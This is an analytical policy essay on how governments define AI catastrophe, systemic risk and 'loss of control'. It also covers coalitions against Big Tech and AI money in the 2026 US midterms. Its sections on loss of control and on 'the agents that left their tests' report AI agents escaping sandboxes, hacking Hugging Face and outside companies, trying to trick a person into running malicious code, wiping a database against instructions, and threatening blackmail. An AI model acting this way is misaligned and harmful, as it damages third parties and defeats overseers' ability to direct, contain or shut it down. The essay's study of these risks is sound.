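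Publishing a number can also prompt people to ask why smaller disasters are acceptable. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating, with thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion. Kyrylenko (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*, asked readers of a conservative magazine how many victims it takes for AI to count as a catastrophe. Her headline presented the threshold as Anthropic's, though California had enacted it a year earlier. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected instead that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release, a criticism that doesn't depend on the number chosen.

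### How Europe came to say "systemic"

The European Union took the term "systemic risk" from finance, where it means the danger that trouble at one bank spreads through the financial system and damages the wider economy. Regulators wrote rules for this risk after the 2008 crisis. In 2022 the EU's Digital Services Act extended the term to social harm, requiring very large online platforms to assess risks to elections, fundamental rights, children and public health, among other things.

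ChatGPT appeared while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the EU scrambled in 2023 to change the act to deal with generative models. The final text defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The harm must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", through the products that companies build on one model.

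Under this definition, someone worried about biological weapons and someone worried about discrimination could support the same provision. An introductory passage of the act lists both, along with major accidents, disinformation and models that copy themselves. The International AI Safety Report uses "systemic risks" more narrowly.

Because the definition was broad, the argument shifted to the code of practice, a voluntary document that explains how developers can comply with the act. The first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks. The third, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the act protested, and the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process, complaining that the code neglected the public's access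 to reliable information.

The final code of July 2025 names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more freedom to decide which ones matter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the act and created legal uncertainty.

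Campaigners for civil rights therefore got their concerns into the law but only partly into the instructions for following it. The four named risks, apart from manipulation, are close to those in California's definition. This may reflect company lobbying, but developers also had better tests of whether models help with weapons than of how they affect democracy.

### The federal bills of late 2026

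A bill can also leave its main term undefined. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework whose rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depended on "severe risk", which it left undefined. It also warned that definitions can take years. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents, and four years later officials had still not settled which incidents must be reported. In July, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, announced a bill on shutting down AI systems that could cause "catastrophic harm".

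The main bills before Congress by December would let the government act before a disaster. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Schiff's bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

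The SAFE AI Act departs furthest from measuring harm by casualties. It would let CAISI, the federal testing centre, require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors. Such a ban would guard against Good's intelligence explosion, and a regulator could enforce it without estimating how many people might die.

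In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs spoke of public safety, critical infrastructure, models that "hack other companies' systems", and emergency powers over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Maloy, the only Republican of the three sponsors, said companies should be able to show that "they've done their homework". None of the three mentioned extinction, although their bill would do more to limit the development of superintelligence than any of the laws that define a catastrophe by its death toll.

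## Loss of control: the name governments use for misalignment

California's law, New York's law and the FRONTIER Act all list the danger that a developer might lose control of its model, which has little to do with the number of casualties. Officials often write "loss of control" where AI researchers would write "misalignment", but misalignment refers to how a system tends to behave, while loss of control depends on how far people can still intervene.

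"Loss of control" is a fairly new phrase in writing about AI, although the worry goes back to Turing. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation group Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works on the dangers of advanced AI. They found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four definitions from policy documents, but most of the works never used the phrase.

### The definitions

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defined a loss of control scenario as one in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition clarified that a scenario could count even if recovery was possible, by changing the condition to say that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the new wording for emergency planning because that wording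 excludes smaller failures, which need a less urgent response.

The EU's code of practice sets a lower bar. Its definition, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Two American texts take different approaches again: Hawley and Blumenthal's Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, and *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Valerie Foushee offered to the House defence bill.

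| Text | What counts | Must the AI have its own goals? | Must recovery be impossible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Systems operate outside anyone's control | No | There must be "no clear path" to it |
| The 2026 edition | Same | No | No, but it must be extremely costly |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No; misalignment is one possible source | No |
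| U.S. Senate bill, 2025 | Any of seven behaviours, from breaking a rule to subverting a shutdown | No; unintended goals are one of the seven | No |
| U.S. House of Representatives amendment, 2026 | Systems resist shutdown or evade oversight, and nobody can reliably contain or stop them | No | Only where it counts as a "catastrophic risk" |

None of the five specifies how quickly control is lost. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* distinguished active loss of control, in which a system behaves in ways that undermine its overseers, from passive loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to systems that are too fast or opaque to check, or stop checking because they trust the results. Passive loss of control would usually take years. Both editions of the report concentrate on the active kind. Most of the seven behaviours in the Senate bill are acts that happen at an identifiable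 time, so the bill would be hard to apply to a gradual increase in dependence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* expects control to be lost gradually and grades the warning signs by level. At level 5, control mechanisms have fundamentally failed and corrective measures no longer work.

Stix and colleagues use a real case to show how much the definitions differ. A coding system wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The EU definition arguably covers this, because the user could not reliably direct the system, but the *International AI Safety Report* definition does not, because regaining control was simple. The Senate bill covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would include a chatbot that answers in French after its operator told it to use English. The bill uses the definition only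 to decide what a federal testing programme should measure, so the breadth does less harm than it would in a criminal law.

Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions will cause false alarms. They propose three degrees: deviation, which is easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which is very damaging but possible to contain; and strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction. They separate the first two with a threshold that American officials use for national-level events, about $1.4 billion in inflation-adjusted losses. They score a scenario as 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion), so the threshold is 62 out of 100 and doubling the cost adds only about two points.

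Only 12 of the 40 scenarios were concrete enough to score, and four of those ended in extinction. Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for a scenario's severity and its persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). Their chart therefore cannot show when a disaster is severe but quickly stopped, the outcome that good emergency planning should produce.

### Misaligned but under control, and the reverse

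The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* defines misalignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values. Its example is an early chatbot that threatened to blackmail and hack a philosophy professor. Nobody had intended this, so the chatbot was misaligned, but it could not escape its developer's control.

People can also lose control when a system does exactly what someone wants. The same report points out that one person could tell a capable enough system to resist interference and ignore all later requests. Some people might do this on principle. The report quotes a founding figure of modern machine learning who argued that "we should not resist succession" by AI. Companies that hold no such belief might still give up control under competitive pressure.

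Solving alignment would not rule out a loss of control. Stix and colleagues expect that AI systems will eventually have enough access, permissions and ability to cause one once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even long discussions of the subject rarely define control itself. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. That takes four things:

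- People must be able to set goals and change them.
- They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The goals of the parts of a system must fit the goals of the whole.

Misalignment is a failure of the fourth, so on this account it is one of four ways to lose control. Humanity could also lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if AI systems disrupted the food supply so badly that people could no longer get what they need.

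### Why the phrase suits officials

Officials seldom explain why they use the phrase "loss of control", but their documents suggest some reasons. One is that the phrase does not require a theory of an AI system's goals. An inspector can test whether a shutdown command works without knowing a general-purpose model's "goals", which the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* says researchers do not understand well and cannot observe directly.

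The phrase also names an outcome that a state can prepare for. A government plans for a power cut without knowing whether a storm or a saboteur will cause it, and it can plan the same way for an AI system that nobody can stop. RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government, defined loss of control in a report on emergency preparedness.

Other fields already use the phrase "loss of control". Stix and colleagues found American defence documents that apply it to an enemy taking over a nuclear or autonomous weapon. Nuclear regulators use it for runaway chain reactions and for missing radioactive material, and aviation authorities use it for an aircraft that leaves its intended flight path. The meanings vary so much, even within one industry, that Stix and colleagues could not derive a definition for AI from them. These other uses make the phrase sound familiar to officials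 but don't give them a method to apply to AI.

An interviewee in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* links loss of control to national security differently, by defining national security as protecting a society's ability to govern itself. On that definition, a loss of control threatens national security whichever country built the system, so officials can treat AI as a security problem even when there is no foreign enemy.

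### What governments then work on

The EU code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving AI models, but none specifically for loss of control. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces these deadlines. From the day a developer learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The nearest case to loss of control, a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage, counts as a cybersecurity breach. The code also lists AI models among "insider threats", along with disgruntled employees and industrial spies.

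Containment is another favoured topic. The Senate bill would have the Department of Energy recommend containment protocols and contingency plans based on its tests. Stix and colleagues advise governments to limit where an AI system works, what it can reach and what it may do, because people can decide these things now, while the role of a model's own abilities and tendencies is still poorly understood.

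Testing for dangerous abilities has also grown. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* lists ten abilities that might help a system undermine control, including deception, persuasion and making copies of itself. OpenAI ran or commissioned tests for all ten before it released its o1 models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a separate section on assessing loss-of-control risk. But the Institute for Security and Technology found, when it examined a proposed federal framework in June 2026, that metrics for loss of control did not yet exist.

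The question of what goals an AI system should have gets much less attention in policy texts. A model that perfectly obeyed a dictator would pass the EU's test, just as it would solve Bostrom's control problem. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* defines misalignment in terms of "human intentions", which can be those of developers, users or society as a whole, depending on the context, so it leaves open whose intentions should count. The gap is smaller in budgets, since the largest grant programme of Britain's AI Security Institute is for alignment.

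### From expert reports into bills

The phrase "loss of control" moved from expert reports into law within a year. The *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025. The EU's code followed in July, and independent experts drafted its safety chapter for the European Commission. In California, an expert report on AI policy mentioned loss of control before SB 53 listed it among the incidents developers must report. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill that September.

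Foushee's June 2026 amendment would apply the idea to military purchasing. It would stop the Defense Department from paying for any advanced model that shows it can, without human authorisation, resist shutdown, evade oversight or materially deceive the people responsible for it, "regardless of whether such resistance or evasion is successful". A single laboratory test showing such behaviour might therefore rule out a model the department already uses.

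Using the phrase "loss of control" did not guarantee a bill full support. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised a draft federal bill for its focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed its preemption of state laws. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would send reports of loss of control to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

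### The agents that left their tests

Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed escapes from test environments before they signed the White House Accord. An OpenAI agent escaped in the summer of 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Google said that one of its models had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google explained that the model had treated the credentials it guessed as part of the exercise. If so, the model may have been mistaken about where the test ended rather than misaligned, but it still entered systems that Google did not want it to enter.

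The EU code, California's law and the Senate bill all predate these incidents by about a year, so the incidents cannot explain why governments adopted the phrase. But they did make the danger seem less remote. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of Britain's upper house, had described experts as divided over when, if ever, active loss of control would become a significant risk. In August 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the agents had taken unauthorised actions in the AI Security Institute's tests, including trying to trick a person into running malicious code.

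European officials described the disclosures as a matter of control. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quoted the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". She did not mention what the agents had been trying to do. OpenAI's own web page about the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, has "misalignment" in its address.

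Whether European law covers the incidents is in dispute. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers argue the AI Act's exemption for research applies to testing inside a company. The voluntary code of practice does cover risks during development. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

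Whether these incidents count as loss of control also depends on the definition. If the companies could stop their agents once they noticed, the incidents were not loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report* defines it. They fit the EU definition much better, because the developers had failed to direct their models reliably. The Senate bill would also cover them, because the agents operated "beyond the scope intended" by the people running them.

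### Were the companies in control before?

Chin and colleagues cite the objection that people never had control of AI and so cannot lose it. The incidents partly support this. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares that even staff at AI companies "feel powerless to control the pace of change". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea, which suggests that they were not fully confident of their control.

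The phrase might also make the companies seem less responsible. "Loss" can suggest that the loss happened by itself, even though a company had decided what its agent could access and how closely to watch it. Krueger objected to the word "accident" for much the same reason.

Control comes in degrees, which answers the first objection. A company that could never predict what a model will do may still be able to switch it off, and it can lose that ability. Nor does losing control always excuse the company, just as a driver who loses control of a car may still be to blame for speeding. The law can also place the duty on the developer before anything goes wrong. The EU code requires signatories to assess and reduce the risk, and the Senate bill would fine developers at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part in testing. The excuse is more of a danger in California and New York, where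 a company might not have to report a loss of control that injured nobody.

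## Child safety and opposition to Big Tech: alliances across US parties, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, American groups that worry about AI models escaping their test environments have found allies among bereaved parents, trade unions, actors and religious leaders. These allies have victims or voters behind them, whereas an escape that hurts no one leaves no victim to testify about it. Many of the allies care little about loss of control, but they distrust the same companies.

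| Event | Who joined | Appeal | What it won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign for SB 1047, 2024 | AI researchers, unions, artists, women's and parents' groups | Companies won't put safety first unless the law makes them | The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it |
| Chatbot lawsuits, 2024 to 2026 | Bereaved parents, later state attorneys general | Companies gave children a dangerous product | A settlement, limits on one service and new state rules |
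| Senate vote on preemption, July 2025 | Senators of both parties, Republican governors, child-safety and privacy groups | States must be able to protect children and consumers | States kept the power to regulate AI |
| Pro-Human Assembly, September 2026 | Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon, unions, clergy, a former Anthropic researcher | People, not a few rich companies, should control AI | Publicity, but no law so far |

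### From SB 1047 to the chatbot lawsuits

The campaign group Parents Together supported SB 1047, although the bill dealt with mass casualties and comparable disasters and had no provision on children. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a forum post that reproduces the sponsors' list of supporters, also names the National Organization for Women, several large unions, more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies and more than 180 artists. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that the *Star Wars* actor Mark Hamill and Fran Drescher, president of the actors' union, signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill. Drescher's union had gone on strike in 2023 partly to stop studios from replacing performers with digital copies.

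The bill's opponents also formed a broad alliance. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), signatories from "across the ideological spectrum" objected that the bill regulated how companies develop models instead of how people misuse them. After the veto, one of the sponsors blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry" in a statement on the California State Senate's website. The sponsors kept working together. Two years later, the Center for AI Safety's political arm, the youth group Encode and an affiliate of Economic Security California Action, the third sponsor, signed the letter to the US Senate.

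Megan Garcia brought the best-known chatbot lawsuit in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's part in his death. Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November. In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle Garcia's case, so no jury ruled on whether they were liable.

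Politicians interested in both these deaths and the danger of frontier models did not need to combine the two problems and handled them in separate bills. Newsom signed SB 53, which covers frontier models, in September 2025. Two weeks later he signed a law that makes operators of companion chatbots respond to talk of suicide and remind children that they are not talking to a person. Hawley and Blumenthal, whose Senate bill would require tests of models for loss of control, introduced another bill that October to keep AI companions away from minors.

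In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors (Hashim and Irwin 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). They followed New Mexico's case against Meta, which relied on consumer-protection law. States can use such law against a harmful or misleading product without waiting for a new AI statute, but it would be hard to apply to a model that no consumer has used.

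### The vote of 99 to 1

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use Trump's tax bill to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the ban as the top priority of large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. In its *Statement on U.S. Senate Vote Against 10-Year AI Safety Law Ban* (2025), the child-safety group Common Sense Media objected that the provision would have made states choose between broadband funding and their own AI safety laws.

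The ban also divided Republicans. According to The Star's *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025), 17 Republican governors urged Congress to drop it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect children online and to save her state's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. On 29 June she agreed to a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas that shortened the ban to five years and exempted state laws on both subjects.

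The law firm Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) explains that the exemption covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and that critics expected this wording to cause a wave of litigation. A state that required chatbots to check their users' ages, for instance, might have had to defend the cost of the checks in court. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, said the deal "does nothing to protect kids or consumers", according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*.

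Blackburn withdrew the next day. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) names her, Cantwell and the Republican Susan Collins as sponsors of the amendment that removed the ban. The Senate passed the amendment at about 4:30 a.m. on 1 July.

The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz voted to remove the ban once his compromise had failed. He told reporters that the deal "protected kids" and could have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. If he was right, one senator's support would have been enough to pass a five-year ban. Both sides had used child safety as an argument.

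The result still mattered for frontier AI, because a ban might have blocked the laws on catastrophic risk that California and New York passed later that year. But the public case against the ban had little to do with catastrophe. When Cantwell celebrated the vote in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, her examples of what states could now do were fighting robocalls and deepfakes and making self-driving cars safe.

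### Sanders, Bannon and "pro-human" AI

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence had already attracted signatories from both parties. On 15 September 2026 the institute held a Pro-Human Assembly. The planned speakers listed by Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, included Sanders, an independent senator on the left; Bannon, Trump's former strategist; Blackburn; Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives; the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco; and an evangelical leader. Garcia was also due to speak, as was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic over safety fears.

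The declaration behind the event calls for protecting human agency, avoiding concentrations of power and holding companies accountable. People can call themselves pro-human without accepting a particular theory of what AI will do. Bannon told Curi that "the Oligarchs" had endangered mankind by lying about the dangers of acceleration. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, wanted politicians to prioritise safety as much as innovation. Some speakers planned to emphasise jobs, mental health and child safety in the coming elections, because voters worried about these as well as about extinction.

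The Future of Life Institute also helped found the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations on four continents. On its website, the coalition opposes "a handful of corporations" that it says want to decide everyone's future. One of its five programmes develops campaigns using messages "proven to move people from concern to action", so its members evidently choose their words with recruitment in mind. Curi considered it very uncertain whether such alliances would lead to policy.

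### The letter of 16 September 2026

The day after the assembly, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of both parties in the Senate, which was working on a federal AI law. The groups that joined Americans for Responsible Innovation in signing the letter had very different purposes. Common Sense Media and Design It For Us campaign on young people's safety online, and the Institute for Family Studies promotes marriage and family life. Consumer Reports and Public Citizen represent consumers. The Future of Life Institute, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund work on catastrophic risk. Malo Bourgon of MIRI, the institute that began with Friendly AI, signed as an individual.

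The letter is mostly about frontier models. It mentions chatbots for children once, near the end, among other measures that deserve attention.

| Demand | Whom it mainly concerns | Status in the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Government, not companies, sets binding safety standards | Developers of advanced AI | Minimum |
| Independent audits are mandatory | Developers of advanced AI | Minimum |
| Federal law sets a floor and states may go further | Everyone who relies on a state AI law | Minimum |
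| Whistleblowers get protection | Staff of AI companies | Further measure |
| Chatbots meet additional safety requirements for children | Children and parents | Further measure |

The third demand gave child-safety groups the clearest reason to sign, since it would preserve state laws on chatbots as well as those on catastrophic risk. They also gave up little by signing, because they could still campaign for chatbot rules elsewhere.

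The organisations disagreed about which danger mattered most but agreed on an opponent and a remedy. In the letter, they accused AI companies of releasing products that endanger users and of not being fully open about loss-of-control incidents. A group that cares about only one of these failures can still conclude that companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules".

Such an agreement becomes harder to keep once someone has to settle the details. Suppose Congress required an independent audit before every release. A consumer group might want auditors to look for bad financial advice, a children's group for sexual conversations with minors, and a catastrophic-risk group for attempts to evade shutdown. All three would support the law, but they would compete when an agency drew up the list of tests, especially if there was time for only some of them. Benford and Snow describe similar quarrels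 in movements that had widened their message to attract supporters.

Groups do not need such a list to oppose a bill, because each can reject it for its own reasons. This helps explain why the alliance's clearest success was stopping preemption. By December 2026, none of the main bills before Congress had passed, but all of them would leave stronger state laws in force, as the letter had asked. The letter's influence on them is unknown, because that summer's escapes and hacking had also put pressure on Congress.

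### Money in the 2026 midterms

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, describes three factions that spent money on the 2026 congressional elections, mainly through super PACs. These groups can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

| Faction | Main groups | Main donors | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Right | Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | One federal law that overrides the states | Lost the three competitive general-election races it chose |
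| AI Safety | Public First | Anthropic and its staff | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
| AI Populists | Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together | AI company employees, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make AI industry money a liability for candidates | All its targets lost |

Gage put spending as of 6 November at $27.9 million for the Tech Right and $44.4 million for the other two factions combined. These figures come from a tracker run by the news outlet Transformer. A program collects new Federal Election Commission filings every six hours, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*. In April, the industry's side had been ahead, with $8.15 million to the safety side's $3.56 million (Transformer, 2026).

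Other counts suggest that $27.9 million is too low. Leading the Future and its affiliates had already spent $28.4 million by mid-October, according to Hashim and Irwin. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a different tracker that put spending by all AI super PACs at $79 million, $6.7 million above Gage's total. Gage also noted that filings showed $3.2 million for one Senate candidate, while press reports gave $4.8 million. But even if the industry side spent the entire additional $6.7 million, the safety side would still have outspent it by almost $10 million.

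Almost a third of the money went to a single primary in New York. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $21.3 million spent for or against Alex Bores, the sponsor of the state's RAISE Act. Public First's side spent far more than Leading the Future's, but Bores came second. The industry's network had defeated him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

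### Did the money change the results?

The populists' two groups opposed ten candidates, nine of them Republicans, and all ten lost. Their record is 11 defeats for 11 targets because both groups opposed the Ohio senator Jon Husted, who is counted twice. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

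PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), which uses election filings up to 13 November, shows how strong the Democratic wave was. Of the money that the two main Republican super PACs for Congress spent in decided races, 3% and 4% went to the winning side, compared with 100% and 91% for their Democratic counterparts. A group that opposed mostly Republicans could therefore have had an almost perfect record without changing any votes.

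Public First offers a better test because it supported candidates of both parties on the same issue. If its money or message had decided races, its Republicans should have done well too, but most of them lost. In Florida's 25th district, where the usual sides were reversed, Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat Scott Singer, the Republican backed by Public First. One district is weak evidence, but the result fits the view that party mattered more than AI money.

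Records of wins can also mislead because groups choose which races to back. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency industry's main network won all 74 races in which it backed a favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. AI groups likewise spent little on races where money might have decided a seat in November. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

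The advertisements make it even harder to trace votes to AI policy, because they can persuade voters who have expressed no opinion about AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a candidate in Utah for fighting back against Trump's MAGA movement, while an advertisement in Texas praised a Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

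Local votes on AI data centres are better evidence of what people thought, because no party's name was on the ballot question. The industry lost 40 of the 41 votes. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, took the results as a sign of united anger at the technology industry. However, some of the measures responded to particular projects, and a person can vote against a nearby data centre because of its noise or electricity use without wanting audits of frontier models.

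Anger about AI may also have contributed to the wave. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centres with helping Democrats in important races, and Democrats in more than 130 contests ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. If these advertisements helped, treating the wave as a separate cause understates the issue's influence. But the candidates chose to run them, so their success would be little evidence of what the AI groups' spending achieved.

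### Voters and victims

Supporters of the alliance can point out that the older arguments about AI concern extinction, which nobody can describe from experience, while Garcia can describe what happened to her son. Unions and churches also have members in every state, unlike research institutes. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres, combined in one question, were a crucial or major factor in their vote.

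A candidate could also win with the more alarming message. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for senator in Michigan, called AI "the existential crisis of our time" and wanted to ban superintelligence. He won, but the year was so good for Democrats that the result shows only that the message did not make him lose.

Critics worry that legislators will pass rules for chatbots and think they have done enough. Age checks and suicide protocols would not have stopped the agents that broke into other companies' computers. So far, chatbot laws have not obviously displaced laws on frontier models. California passed both within weeks of each other, and the children's groups signed the September letter, which put frontier models first.

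The danger that an exception for children will win over opponents of preemption is better documented. Suppose 45 senators support a ban on state AI laws, 40 oppose it for various reasons, and 15 oppose it only because it would cancel child-safety laws. The ban fails 55 to 45. If the ban exempted child-safety laws, the 15 would support it and it would pass 60 to 40, but states would still lose their laws on frontier models.

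Cruz's offer to Blackburn worked much this way, and politicians have returned to the idea since. In December 2025, Trump told his advisers to draft a law that would override state AI laws but leave child-safety protections alone. Public Knowledge, which had endorsed the FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption in July 2026, still signed the September letter asking Congress not to give up strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Garcia told Curi that parents like her would not accept a good law on children's online safety in exchange for a bad AI law. The alliance depends on such refusals, because members who get what they want have less reason to stay.

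### Whose money, and whose interests?

Opposition to Big Tech is an awkward message for groups that take money from AI companies. According to Gage, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First network. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the use of its donations on elections. This limits the company's direct role, but a nonprofit that can pay for staff and lobbying with one donor's money can spend other donors' money on campaigns. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts OpenAI, Anthropic and a few rich individuals together as "Big AI", with no exception for safety-minded donors, and puts their gifts to super PACs and secretive nonprofits at more than $180 million.

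Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, argue from the left that fear of extinction serves AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were spending their investors' money very quickly, and a coordinated slowdown would free them from having to outspend each other. Wimbish and Dayen compare this to a cartel and think existing laws could deal with AI's harms. Hallas (2026), in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*, reports a related warning that safety rules would push aside American companies that favour open models.

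These critics identify a real interest, but the September letter is a poor example of it, because a cartel would want to write its own rules and the signatories asked Congress to take that power away from companies. Binding rules can still favour large firms. A $5 million audit would cost a developer earning $20 million a year a quarter of its revenue, but one earning $50 billion only 0.01%. Legislators can limit this effect by exempting small developers, as California did when it reserved its extra duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The same audit would cost each of those companies less than 1% of its revenue.

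## One Chinese word for safety and security

When Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, English speakers could see that the government wanted to signal a change. A Chinese translation could easily hide the change, because *anquan* (安全) means both. The word covers protection from harm that a system does, as when a car's software misses a pedestrian, and from harm done to a system, as when a hacker takes over the car. Chinese officials also use it for political security, the protection of Communist Party rule. If a company announces that its chatbot has passed an *anquan* test, the chatbot may have refused to give dangerous medical advice, withstood an attack or avoided stating a forbidden opinion about Taiwan.

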